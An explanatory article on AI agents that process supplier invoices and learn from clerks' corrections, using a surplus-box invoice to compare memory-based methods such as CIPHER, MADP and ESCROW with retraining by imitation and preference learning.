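# AI agents that learn from human corrections in back-office work, and the risks of removing the humans

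## What is back-office work, and what does a learning agent do in it?

Back-office work is the clerical work that customers don't see and that keeps a company's records and payments in order, such as entering invoices, keeping the books, paying suppliers, and checking the accounts against the bank's records. Companies have automated parts of it for decades and are now handing more of it to agents. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps and uses other software to do it. It is built on a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Vendors sell many of these agents on the promise that they improve each time a person corrects them.

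Suppose a supplier of cardboard boxes bills a company for 105 units at $18.40 each, or $1,932.00. The company ordered 100 at that price, but its warehouse counted 105 on arrival. A person or a software agent has to decide whether to pay for 105, pay for 100, or hold the invoice and ask. This situation is common enough that software makers plan for it. Microsoft's *Receive more items than ordered* describes companies that keep a surplus because returning it would cost more or because the supplier offers a discount.

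### One invoice, from arrival to payment

The invoice arrives in accounts payable, the function that receives, checks, records and pays suppliers' invoices. It is often a PDF or a scanned image, so the first job is to extract the supplier, invoice number, date, quantities, prices, tax and total as data. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes a tool that finds and labels these fields with language models instead of the company's earlier recognition engine. Simple checks can catch some misreadings. *MADP* (2026), which describes a multi-agent invoice pipeline, lists several: subtotal plus tax must equal the total, line quantities must add up, the invoice date must come before the due date, and the VAT rate must be a legal one. The box invoice passes, since 105 times $18.40 is $1,932.00. This establishes that the software read the page correctly, but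 not that the company owes the money.

A three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order (the company's request, with the agreed quantities and prices) and the goods receipt (the warehouse's record of what arrived). In Microsoft's finance software, according to Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, the invoiced quantity must equal the received quantity, while the unit price and line total must match the order within a tolerance the buyer sets. In one example, a company orders machines at 8,000 each and the supplier bills 8,100, which passes because the tolerance is 8%. In another, a computer mouse ordered at 40 and billed at 41 fails because the tolerance is 2%.

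The same test applied to the boxes gives this:

| What the software checks | On the invoice | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 105 | 105 on the goods receipt | equal |
| Unit price | $18.40 | $18.40 on the order | equal |
| Line total | $1,932.00 | $1,840.00 on the order | 5% over |

Microsoft's examples use tolerances of 10% and 15% for line totals, and the box invoice would pass under either. A company with a 3% limit would stop it. A company using other software might also stop it. Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* describes comparing the quantity and unit price on the invoice with those on the order, which here means comparing 105 with 100. The same three documents can therefore pass at one company and fail at another without either company making a mistake.

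An invoice that is stopped becomes an exception, a case that the standard rules cannot settle. Many exceptions have ordinary causes. In Microsoft's second example, a warehouse worker is interrupted and doesn't post the goods receipt, so the match fails even though the computers have arrived. To clear an exception, someone has to find out what happened and then decide what to do. In Sage Intacct, the purchasing manager either corrects the lines that caused the warning or overrides it. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes a setting that requires someone to approve an invoice with a discrepancy before it can enter the books.

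Whether the company should pay for the extra five boxes depends on whether it kept them, which none of the three documents shows. If it did, it probably owes for them. Under the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, a buyer may refuse an excess quantity but must pay the contract rate for any of it the buyer takes. UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, adds in its digest of cases that the buyer must notify the seller of a wrong quantity, and cites a 1999 Ontario decision that a delivery within an agreed margin of 10% is not an excess. A domestic purchase may fall under other law, but a clerk who pays for 105 boxes still has good grounds.

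The invoice also needs coding, which means assigning it to the right supplier, ledger account (the heading in the company's books), tax code and cost centre (the department that bears the expense). Past invoices are the usual guide. Sage Intacct's *Accounts Payable* describes a feature that predicts tax details from earlier transactions and supplier patterns. An invoice for boxes is easy to code, but some purchases are harder. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.99 for accountancy fees and 0.68 for the directors' loan account. A score of 1 means that the software put every invoice that belongs under a heading there, and no others. The gap is probably because an accountant's bill is easy to recognise, while a bill for something a director bought privately may not show that the purchase was private.

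Next comes approval, in which an authorized person accepts the entry as it stands. Payment usually happens in batches, and a company can add a second approval at this stage. Oracle's *Approving Payment Batches* states that its software does not submit a batch for processing until an approver has accepted it. The last step is reconciliation, in which the company compares the payments in its books with the lines on its bank statement. The case is closed when a debit of $1,932.00 appears in both. Reconciliation finds lost, duplicated and unrecorded payments, but not bad decisions, because an invoice that the company wrongly paid at $1,840.00 also reconciles.

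### How an agent differs from earlier automation

*Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines an agent for digital work as a model together with a "harness". The model proposes the next action. The harness is the surrounding software, which collects the material the model reads, carries out the proposed action in the company's files and applications, and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is done. On the box invoice, such an agent might look up the supplier, fetch the order and the goods receipt, find the difference of five units, search the company's written policy, and draft a proposal to pay for 100 units and ask the supplier for a credit note of $92.00 for the other five.

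*TRACE* (2026) describes a run of this kind on a consulting firm's invoice for $45,000. The agent reads the company's written procedure, finds the firm listed as approved and low-risk in the supplier table, finds an order for the same amount in the order table, and treats the invoice as matched. But the procedure is out of date. Current policy sends every invoice above $25,000 to the procurement department for review. The supplier's record has a flag for that review, and the order shows procurement's approval as pending, but the old procedure does not require the agent to check the flag on invoices below $50,000. An agent like this is easy to direct because it can act on plain-language instructions, but it can make errors when nobody keeps those instructions up to date.

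A fixed rule, such as a matching tolerance, gives the same result for the same numbers until a person changes the setting. Such a rule could handle the surplus boxes without an agent. Microsoft's *Manage over/under delivery for purchase orders* describes a permitted range around the ordered quantity; in its example, the software accepts a delivery of 492 pieces against an order of 500. The reason to use an agent is to handle exceptions that are too varied, and individually too rare, for anyone to write a rule for each.

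*ProAgent* (2023) describes software robots, sold as robotic process automation, as programs that either call other software directly or imitate a user's actions on the screen. A robot can copy the figure 105 from an emailed invoice into the ledger, but it can decide whether to pay for 105 only if its script already covers the case. There is little direct evidence on how robots and agents compare in live operations. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), which tests the two in healthcare, notes that earlier trials of language models in this role used news portals, online shops and pages built for the experiment.

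Learning from corrections is older than agents. *CloudScan* (2017) describes an invoice reader from the software company Tradeshift that classified short runs of words as an invoice number, a date, a total and so on. It showed the result next to the original PDF, and the user could retype any field. Once the user accepted the invoice, Tradeshift added the corrected version to the data it used to train the classifier. Vendors now advertise a very similar arrangement for agents, but the person corrects a different kind of output. This type of classifier returns a label from a fixed list, so a correction shows unambiguously whether a string is, for example, the total. An agent returns a course of action, sometimes across several systems and with an explanation, and a clerk's change to it can mean many things.

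### The learning loop

The cycle has the same outline in nearly every product:

output → review → correction or approval → update → next output

In the running example, the output is the proposal to pay for 100 units. A clerk, the reviewer, compares it with the documents. *MADP* reports that this takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with around 120 seconds to process the same invoices entirely by hand. These figures come from the system's own deployment. The clerk knows that the warehouse kept the surplus, so the clerk makes a correction, changing the quantity from 100 to 105 and the amount to $1,932.00. Accepting the proposal unchanged would have been an approval.

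After a correction, something has to change in the agent, or the clerk will make the same correction next month. Either the correction is saved as text that the agent reads before later cases, or developers use it to retrain the model. The agent's next output shows whether it learned the right thing. Suppose the same supplier bills for 208 boxes on an order for 200, and the warehouse has counted and kept all 208. The agent should propose paying for 208. Because that number wasn't in the correction, the agent has to apply the reasoning behind the earlier answer instead of just repeating the answer.

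A learning agent learns partly from implicit feedback, which the reviewer produces without any extra work, just by doing the job. *MADP* stores five items for each correction: the original value, the corrected value, the field name, the document type and the supplier category. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an essay whose author works with PredictAP, a vendor of invoice-coding software, adds weaker signals. A long time spent on one field may indicate doubt about it, and the order in which an accountant corrects the fields may show which of them depend on each other. According to the essay, PredictAP retrains its models on customers' corrections every day. Implicit signals are easy to misread, however, because a reviewer could spend five minutes on a field either because the case is hard or because of a phone call.

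Approvals are implicit feedback too. CloudScan treated every field in an accepted invoice as correct, including fields the user didn't change, which is reasonable as long as the user checked them.

Explicit feedback is what the reviewer states on request: a yes or no to whether an explanation helped, a choice from a list of reasons, or a sentence on why the proposal was wrong. According to the essay, free text is easy to write but hard for a system to learn from, while a multiple-choice list is easy to learn from but works only if its designer foresaw the right options. Free text is less of a problem for an agent that includes a language model, which can at least read the sentence.

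The boxes show how much a stated reason adds to a correction. A change from 100 to 105 could mean that the clerk is following a rule to pay for whatever the warehouse received, following a rule to tolerate differences under $100, doing this one supplier a favour, or in a hurry. A note that reads "we kept the extra five, so we pay for them" rules out most of these explanations. But writing one takes the clerk perhaps ten seconds per correction, all day, which is presumably why so many designs rely on implicit corrections, which come without a reason.

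### What firms run now

Agents already handle large sums. Coupa (2026), which makes purchasing and payment software, announced in August that its payment agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks in production, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, or about $8,400 each. The company also claimed that one customer saved $2,000 of staff cost in a week for about $27 in AI charges. These figures come from Coupa's own press release, which doesn't include an error rate or the number of customers behind the 14 batches. Coupa said the batches ran "autonomously", but the agent only assembles them. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reports that a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves. Coupa also doesn't claim that this agent learns from corrections.

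Tipalti does say that its AP Agent, announced in October 2026, applies users' corrections and instructions to later invoices, "improving accuracy over time". The agent covers invoice capture, coding, approvals, payments and reconciliation. Users can question or override a single field in ordinary language, and they choose which activities need a person's approval. Here too the vendor is the only source, and its announcement doesn't include any measurement of the improvement or explain how a correction takes effect. SAP's *AUTONOMOUS SPEND* is about as brief, listing an agent that resolves conflicting payment terms using "learned decisions".

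Vendors disagree about how much of the process to hand over to agents. PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing* reports that the agents Ramp launched in October 2025 automate invoice coding, approval and payment. ApprovalMax's agent compares each bill with the supplier's history and points out unusual changes, but it cannot approve, reject or alter anything, according to The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*. The company's finance chief argued that whoever approved a wrong payment remains accountable for it, and that no software can take over that accountability.

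Buyers seem less sure about agents than the sellers do. Basware (2026), another vendor, commissioned a survey of 200 finance leaders. Of these, 61% said their organisations had rolled out agents largely as an experiment, and one in four admitted they did not fully understand what an agent looks like in practice. BILL, which sells payment software to small businesses, reports that 86% of small-business leaders use AI tools in their finances and that 19% trust AI completely.

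## How does an agent learn from corrections without retraining?

A language model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it reads before it answers. Retraining changes the parameters. An agent can learn without retraining if its software saves a sentence or an example from a correction and adds it to the text the model reads later. This saved text is the agent's memory.

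*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for storing what an agent learns as text instead of retraining the model. Retraining a copy for every user is expensive. A retrained copy may also no longer behave as it did in the safety tests its developers ran before release. A person can also read and edit the stored text, which probably matters most to a finance department. If an agent starts paying for goods that nobody ordered, a manager can search its memory for the sentence responsible and delete it.

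### From an edit to a stored preference

Gao and colleagues built a system called CIPHER for writing assistants, which draft a summary or an e-mail that the user then edits. They assumed that a hidden preference drives the edits, that a few words can describe it ("bullet points", for example), and that it varies with the kind of document. CIPHER tries to work out the preference from past edits. Each round goes as follows:

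1. A document arrives, and an encoding model turns its text into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
2. CIPHER compares this vector with the vectors of past documents and retrieves the preferences stored with the k closest ones. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the tests, k was 1 or 5.
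3. If k is more than 1, the language model merges the retrieved preferences into one short phrase.
4. The language model writes the response, with an instruction to suit a user who has that preference.
5. The user edits the response or leaves it alone.
6. CIPHER measures the size of the edit. If it exceeds a set tolerance, the language model reads the versions before and after the edit and states what preference would explain the change. If it doesn't, CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 4, on the grounds that the phrase worked.
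7. CIPHER stores the resulting phrase with the document's vector.

In the first round the memory is empty, so the model writes without any stated preference.

The size of an edit is its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the agent's output y into the user's version y′. Gao and colleagues count these in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The cost of round t, and the total cost C that the agent should keep low over T rounds, are:

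c_t = Δ_edit(y_t, y′_t)

C = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T

The researchers tested CIPHER on two writing tasks of 200 rounds each. In one, the agent summarised news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages, research paper abstracts and film reviews. In the other, it wrote e-mails from four kinds of notes. The preferred style depended on the kind of document. Summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and in bullet points, for instance, while news summaries had to suit young children. The researchers never told the agent which kind of document it had.

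GPT-4 ran the agent and also simulated the user. As the user, it first checked whether a response suited the preference, and rewrote the response only if it didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 changed every response when it was simply asked to edit, even those that already suited the preference.

The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged across three runs. Where the researchers tried two encoding models, it shows the better result for each task.

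| What the agent had to go on | Summaries | E-mails |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| The five most similar past edits, as they stood | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER, with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, supplied by the researchers | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% on summaries and by 73% on e-mails, from an average of 156 tokens per e-mail to about 42. On summaries, however, it saved little more than a third of the editing that an agent given the user's true preference would have saved.

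Storing an explanation of an edit worked better than storing the edit itself. On summaries, agents that read the raw edits did worse than CIPHER, and on e-mails they did hardly better than an agent with no memory, even though they processed roughly three to five times as much text. Using a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than using no memory, probably because an instruction that suits one kind of document spoils another.

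Most of CIPHER's failures on summaries came from step 6. The model often inferred only part of what an edit showed, missing, for example, that the user wanted short sentences or had changed the text to address the reader as "you". Some preferences also took a long time to appear. In a sample of stored phrases, bullet points for Wikipedia pages appeared by round 19, while the question-and-answer format for film reviews was missing at round 12 and present at round 123.

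The 73% reduction in editing for e-mails isn't good evidence that finding similar past cases helps. Only about 26% of the preferences that CIPHER retrieved for e-mails came from the right kind of notes, and choosing at random among the four kinds would give 25%. For summaries, retrieval was right between 66% and 82% of the time, yet editing fell by less. Perhaps the four e-mail preferences had enough in common that a phrase learned from one kind of note still shortened the edits on another.

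The share of responses that the simulated user left unedited rose only slightly over the 200 rounds, so much of the drop in edit distance came from smaller edits. A clerk who still has to open and change most proposals would save less time than that drop implies.

People took part only in a small check. Three people edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from an agent that had been given the true preference. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the other agent's. The researchers had told them which preference to apply, so even here nobody corrected the agent according to their own judgement.

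### The box invoice in memory

Suppose an accounts payable agent used the same method. After the clerk changes its proposal from 100 boxes to 105, the agent stores a vector for the case and a phrase that explains the change.

To infer the reason for an edit, CIPHER's model uses only the text before and after it, not the source document. "100" and "105" alone don't show that the warehouse kept the surplus, so a designer would have to supply the goods receipt and any reason the clerk gave. The agent might then store "pay for any surplus the warehouse keeps". Without that information, it might store "pay the supplier's invoice in full", which explains the edit equally well.

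When the same supplier bills for 208 boxes on an order for 200, the documents resemble the earlier ones, so the agent retrieves the right note. It proposes paying for 208 under either wording. The clerk approves, and under step 6 the agent stores the wording it used, even if that wording doesn't give the true reason.

The difference matters when the supplier bills for 100 boxes at $19.40 each instead of the $18.40 on the order. The supplier, product and layout are the same as before, so the agent is likely to retrieve the note about the surplus, which is irrelevant here. The first wording does no harm because there is no surplus, but the second leads the agent to propose paying the full $1,940.00 without querying the extra $100.00.

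An agent can also fail to find a note it needs. If a paint supplier delivers 52 tins on an order for 50 and the warehouse keeps them all, the reasoning is the same as for the boxes, but the two sets of documents share few words, so the clerk may have to make the same correction again. Gao and colleagues saw a similar confusion between subject and purpose. For some Wikipedia pages on subjects close to film or the news, CIPHER retrieved preferences that belonged to film reviews or news articles.

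They found that one wrong retrieval out of five usually did no damage, because the merging step keeps what most of the retrieved phrases have in common. This works for writing style, which shows in nearly every document. But exceptions are rare, so the merging step may drop the one relevant note if the other four come from the supplier's routine invoices.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much an invoice correction matters. Changing 100 to 105 takes a token or two, while rewording a note to the supplier could take fifty, so an agent that minimises edit distance gains more from learning the clerk's tone than from learning when to pay for a surplus. If the agent also tolerates edits as small as the change to 105, it treats that correction as an approval and stores its own mistaken assumption. An accounts payable system would need to weigh corrections by the money involved or the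 number of wrong fields.

### Keeping a rule to the cases it fits

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured how much harm a useful rule can do when it is used where it doesn't apply. Their agent repaired nine kinds of faulty computer programs. Its feedback came from automated tests of the repaired programs, not from people. After each batch, a language model proposed a rule of at most 360 characters, and the system kept the rule only if it improved results on further tests.

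In eight runs, the agent accepted a rule for programs with boundary errors (mistakes at the edge of a range of values). The rule raised the score on those programs by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent also read the rule before repairing other kinds of programs, scores on four of those kinds fell by 0.117 to 0.461. Averaged over whole runs, the agent scored 0.775 with no new rule, 0.713 when it applied the rule everywhere, and 0.816 when it applied the same rule only to boundary errors.

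The researchers then let the agent collect rules over 12 rounds in each of 27 runs. It averaged 0.848 with a separate memory for each kind of program and 0.785 with one shared memory, which was no better than the 0.793 of an agent that never updated its memory. In another test using the finished memories, the agent scored 0.862 when given the right rule for each task, 0.764 with only its starting instructions, and 0.686 when deliberately given the wrong rule. A wrong rule was worse than no learned rule, which is a reason to let an agent proceed without a stored note when no past case is clearly similar.

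To get the 0.848 average, the researchers told the software which kind of program each task involved. When the software had to work that out itself, the average dropped to 0.810. This is easier in accounts payable, because the matching software already records whether an invoice failed on quantity, on price or because the goods receipt was missing. An agent could file the box correction under surplus quantities and never read it when a price is wrong. It would still need the clerk's reason to tell whether the warehouse kept the surplus or sent it back.

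Cheng and colleagues' agent accumulated rules but didn't improve them. Each of its 63 accepted rules was the first for its kind of program. Kinds that already had a rule came up again 17 times, and none of the proposed replacements passed the tests. A model that already does the task well has less to gain from memory. With a second language model, the agent scored 0.909 before learning anything and 0.914 with separate memories, a difference that chance could explain.

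### Rewriting the instructions for a supplier

While CIPHER adds a retrieved phrase to otherwise fixed instructions, the invoice pipeline in *MADP* rewrites the instructions. Its first program identifies the supplier from the top of the page, the next separates documents that arrived in one file, and another converts the page into structured text. A language model then extracts the fields, using a prompt that lists what to look for and includes a few worked examples. A final program checks the result and sends doubtful documents to a reviewer.

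When the reviewer changes a field, the pipeline compares the old and new values and writes a description of the error. It then adds an example to the extraction prompt or makes an instruction more precise, and numbers each version of the prompt. If the error came from the layout, such as table columns read in the wrong order, the pipeline changes the settings of the program that converts the page. It then applies the correction to similar documents still in the queue and to future ones, which the paper calls "feedback inheritance".

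Suppose the box supplier redesigns its invoice to print the ordered quantity next to the delivered one, and the pipeline extracts the 100 ordered instead of the 105 delivered. A clerk corrects the first invoice. If thirty more from that supplier are in the queue, the pipeline reads them with the new instruction, and the clerk may not need to correct them. A mistaken correction would affect the same thirty invoices just as quickly. Learning which quantity to extract is still easier than learning whether to pay for a surplus, because the right quantity is printed on the invoice.

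*MADP* tests the pipeline on 100 documents, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type. A document counts as correct only if every required field is right. A language model that read the PDF directly got 60% of the documents right. Accuracy rose to 90% with the programs that sort, split and convert documents, to 92.5% with automated checks, and to 98.5% with human corrections.

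The last six percentage points, from 92.5% to 98.5% accuracy, combine two effects. A reviewer's correction fixes the current invoice and may also help the pipeline read later ones more accurately. At 92.5% accuracy, 7.5 documents in every 100 contain an error. If reviewers corrected four-fifths of those documents, accuracy would reach 98.5% even if the pipeline had learned nothing.

Separating the two effects would require a learning curve that plots accuracy before review against the number of corrections so far. *MADP* doesn't include one. It states that error rates are higher for new suppliers and document types until the pipeline has collected enough feedback, and it recommends close human oversight at the start, but it doesn't report how high the rates are or how fast they fall. *MADP* describes the rewriting mechanism clearly but doesn't measure its effect on later invoices.

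*MADP* reports a 97% automation rate because its pipeline handled 926 of 955 documents in live use. The other 29 went to an older text-recognition system or to a manual web portal. The 926 include documents that a person reviewed and corrected inside the pipeline, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% were processed without human review or correction. Elsewhere the paper uses a review rate of 15%, which would come to about 139 of the 926.

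*MADP* projects that a company with 100,000 invoices a year would need 7 people instead of 23, a staff saving of about 70%. This saving doesn't follow from the paper's processing times. At 120 seconds each, 100,000 invoices take about 3,300 hours, which two people could cover working eight hours a day, 220 days a year, but the projection assigns 20 people. Reviewing 15,000 invoices at 45 seconds each takes about 190 hours, but the projection assigns five people. The paper attributes the difference to overhead beyond document handling, so the saving depends mostly on the amount of overhead assumed.

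### Testing a rule before the agent uses it

A new instruction that corrects one error can undo an earlier fix. Programmers catch this problem with regression tests. They keep a test for each fault they have repaired and rerun these tests after every change. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applied this practice to an agent's written rules.

At the Canadian bank BMO, an agent audits the pay slips, tax forms and financial statements that people submit with mortgage applications. The work is similar to accounts payable. The agent checks documents against company policy, and human reviewers override it when it is wrong.

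A language model first divided the bank's 78 policy documents into more than 100 "skills". Each skill is a written procedure for one kind of audit, with links to the policy clauses it is based on. The links let an auditor trace what the agent did back to a clause. When policy changes, they also let the system compare the new clauses with the existing skills and find what is missing.

One revision concerned pay slips. The agent had been multiplying the hourly rate by the hours worked and reporting the result as the base pay stated on the slip. Under the revised skill, the agent copies the printed figure and uses the multiplication only as a cross-check. If the hours are missing, it skips the cross-check but still records the printed figure.

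Reviewers didn't write that rule. According to Shu and colleagues, the bank's experts flag a wrong case and give the expected output, and the system has to find a rule that would also work elsewhere. ESCROW turns each usable override into a test case, consisting of a description of the failure and a task that the agent can run again, with criteria for a correct result. It skips an override if it can't establish the right answer. The update then proceeds in several steps:

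1. The system finds the skills most relevant to the new cases and records how well the agent does with the current versions.
2. Several copies of a language model each study a different batch of cases and propose changes. The system drops a change to a skill unless at least 40% of them proposed to edit that skill.
3. The model combines the remaining proposals and rewrites the skills.
4. The agent runs the new cases and a sample of previously solved ones, using the rewritten skills.
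5. A gate rejects the rewrite if results in any category of case have fallen too far.
6. From the versions that pass, the system keeps those that offer the best combinations of accuracy and running cost, and puts one of them into use.

The gate in step 5 is a simple inequality. If PR_c is the pass rate in category c and ε is the permitted loss, a rewrite passes only if, for every category:

PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(start)

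Shu and colleagues set ε at 5%, so a category that began at 0.80 may not fall below 0.76. They compare each rewrite with the rates at the start of the update cycle. Comparing with the latest accepted version instead could let ten successive losses of 5% reduce a category to 60% of its original rate without failing a test. In one run the gate rejected four of nine rewrites. All four beat an existing version on total accuracy and cost, but each lost too much in at least one category.

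For the box invoice, the clerk's override would become a test in which the warehouse has received and kept 105 boxes and the right payment is $1,932.00. A proposed rule to "pay for the quantity received" would pass this test. If the pool of old cases also includes an invoice on which the warehouse counted a surplus and then returned it, the rule would fail that case, because the agent would pay for goods the company no longer has. The gate allows a small drop in the pass rate, so it would stop the rule only if the sample contained enough such cases.

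Shu and colleagues compared ESCROW with other ways of preparing instructions on 210 test cases not used in the updates. The cases fall into three equal groups: routine cases, cases in which the agent had given values that the documents didn't support, and edge cases that the policy doesn't cover explicitly.

| Instructions given to the agent | Routine | Unsupported values | Edge cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
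| Policy documents as written | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.210 |
| Skills written by a language model | 0.657 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| The same skills, edited by experts | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Skills updated once from all feedback | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.657 |
| AutoSkill, an earlier updating method | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.543 | 0.710 |
| ESCROW | 0.857 | 0.914 | 0.629 | 0.800 |

The agent ran each case three times, and a case counted as passed if any run succeeded, so a single run of each case would give a rate below 0.800. Shu and colleagues also made the three groups of cases equal in size, whereas unsupported values are the dominant risk in ordinary work. For both reasons, the 0.800 doesn't measure the agent's accuracy in daily work.

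The comparison between methods is more reliable. ESCROW passed 28 cases that AutoSkill failed, and AutoSkill passed 9 that ESCROW failed. Chance would rarely produce such a split. The gap was wider when only one run counted. The comparison with the experts is less fair, because they relied on judgement instead of repeatedly testing their edits, as the software did.

ESCROW's results also depend on its settings. In trials where it learned from a smaller set of 40 cases, it scored 0.762 with its standard settings. When the researchers changed only the number of cases that each copy of the model studied, the score fell as low as 0.552, below that of the expert-edited skills. Removing the gate lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.743, a difference that could be noise.

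The case for keeping old tests is stronger. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback from the live system, with 210 cases in each, and updated the skills after every period. One version kept its previously solved cases and tested against them, and the other discarded them. After the first period, the version with old tests passed 84.8% of the cases seen so far, and the version without them passed 85.7%. After the fourth, the version without old tests had lost many of its earlier fixes and passed 70.0%, compared with 83.8% for the version that kept them.

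An ordinary test on new cases would not have revealed this. On 210 unseen cases, the version without old tests rose from 0.786 to 0.800 over the same four rounds, finishing only slightly below the other version's 0.833. A company that judged its agent by overall accuracy on new invoices could fail to notice that clerks were repeating corrections they had made two months earlier.

Strict testing also rejects useful rules. Cheng and colleagues compared their gate with a looser one that looked only at average results on public tests. With separate memories, the looser gate accepted 287 updates, compared with 63 for the strict gate, and the agent's final score was higher (0.953 compared with 0.862). However, eleven of the 287 updates lowered the next test score, while none of the 63 did. That risk might be acceptable in code repair, where a bad fix usually shows up when the program runs. For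 rules that release payments, the stricter gate seems better because a wrong payment can go unnoticed for months.

### Notes the agent writes for itself

An agent can also build up a memory without any corrections. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a "skills" folder for any notes it found useful. The agent did office tasks by typing commands to three pieces of business software: ServiceNow, for IT support and other internal services; ERPNext, for accounts, stock and orders; and GitLab, for software development. The researchers work for ServiceNow. They ran the agent through each set of tasks once with the folder and compared it with an agent that started every task afresh.

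| Software | Tasks | Cost per task without notes | Cost per task with notes | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | $0.78 | $0.44 | +3.4 points |
| ERPNext | 207 | $0.46 | $0.35 | +5.3 points |
| GitLab | 192 | $0.28 | $0.31 | +1.6 points |

On ServiceNow the cost per task fell by 43.7%, mainly because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the software worked. It wrote most of its notes during the first third of the tasks and few after that. The success rate rose by 3.4 points, but this could be chance, since with 330 tasks and a success rate near 74%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Bechard and colleagues used one model and one fixed order of tasks, and they present the figures as evidence that notes help rather than as an estimate of how much.

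The agent wrote 38 files, mostly step-by-step procedures with warnings about pitfalls. In one note on ERPNext, it recorded that switching on the setting "so_required" allowed invoices without a sales order, although the name suggests the opposite. On GitLab the agent wrote only two files, probably because the model's training had already covered the software well. The cost of each GitLab task rose slightly.

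These notes came from the agent's own trial and error. Of the systems tested here, only ESCROW and the *MADP* pipeline drew on corrections people made during their work, and only Shu and colleagues measured whether the resulting rules helped on new cases. The source of the lessons matters because software gives an error message when a command is malformed, but not when a payment is wrong. An agent could learn by trial and error how to post an invoice for boxes, but not that the company pays for any surplus it keeps, because the software would accept an entry for 100 boxes as readily as one for 105.

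## How is a model retrained on corrections?

Retraining stores the lessons from corrections in the model's parameters instead of in a memory. Developers collect logged corrections, run a training program that adjusts the parameters to fit them, and replace the old model with the retrained one. The agent then doesn't have to find the right note before processing each invoice, but a mistaken lesson is harder to find and remove from the parameters than from a memory.

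*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a model can learn from such a log. Each record contains the context x (such as an invoice or order), the agent's output y, and the reviewer's version y′, which is the same as y if the reviewer approves the output. A developer can use y′ as an example for the model to imitate, the pair of versions as evidence that the reviewer prefers y′ to y, and the edit distance between them as a penalty that the model should learn to avoid.

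### Imitation, preference and cost

Imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to write what the reviewer wrote. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model π produces output y in context x. With n records, training looks for the model that maximises:

L_imitation(π) = (1/n) Σ log π(y′_i | x_i)

The sum Σ runs over all the records, numbered by i. The agent's original output doesn't appear in the formula.

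Preference learning uses both versions. Misra and colleagues use a method called Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which maximises:

L_preference(π) = (1/n) Σ log σ( β log[π(y′_i|x_i) / π_ref(y′_i|x_i)] − β log[π(y_i|x_i) / π_ref(y_i|x_i)] )

Here π_ref is the model before retraining, so each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one version. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is positive, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Because the formula depends only on the relative size of the two fractions, the probability of y′ can fall during training as long as the probability of y falls further.

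Cost learning uses the size of the edit, c_i = Δ_edit(y_i, y′_i). Developers first fit a cost model f, which predicts how much editing an output will need, by minimising:

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i, y_i) − c_i)²

They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs and training favours those that score well. The aim is to minimise the average of this quantity over the contexts in the log and the new model's own outputs:

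f(x_i, y) + β log[π(y|x_i) / π_ref(y|x_i)]

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the old one. The cost model may be badly wrong about outputs unlike any in the log, so Misra and colleagues replace f with the highest cost consistent with the log. They acknowledge that this is usually impractical to compute, and left cost learning out of their experiments.

Each method also treats approvals differently. Suppose clerks approve 900 invoices and correct 100. Imitation trains on all 1,000. Preference learning learns nothing from the 900 approvals, because an approved output is unchanged (y′ equals y) and the two halves of the formula cancel. Cost learning uses the approvals as 900 examples of outputs with a cost of zero.

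### A half-corrected invoice

Suppose the agent codes the invoice for 105 boxes to the wrong ledger account and gives it the wrong tax code. The clerk notices the account error but misses the tax code error.

| | Ledger account | Tax code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's output, y | Office supplies (wrong) | T1 (wrong) |
| Clerk's version, y′ | Packaging (right) | T1 (wrong) |
| Right answer | Packaging | T2 |

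Imitation treats the clerk's whole version as correct, so the model becomes more likely to choose both the packaging account and T1 on the next invoice.

Preference learning doesn't make that mistake, at least in a simple case. If the model chooses the account and the tax code independently, the probability of an output is the probability of its account times the probability of its tax code. Both versions contain T1, so its terms cancel, and the expression inside σ becomes:

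β log[π(packaging) / π_ref(packaging)] − β log[π(office supplies) / π_ref(office supplies)]

Nothing here involves the tax code, so the model is as likely to choose T1 as before. It has learned only that the new version is better than the old one. But a real language model writes its output in order. If the tax code comes after the account, the terms may not cancel completely, and training can still make T1 more likely alongside "packaging".

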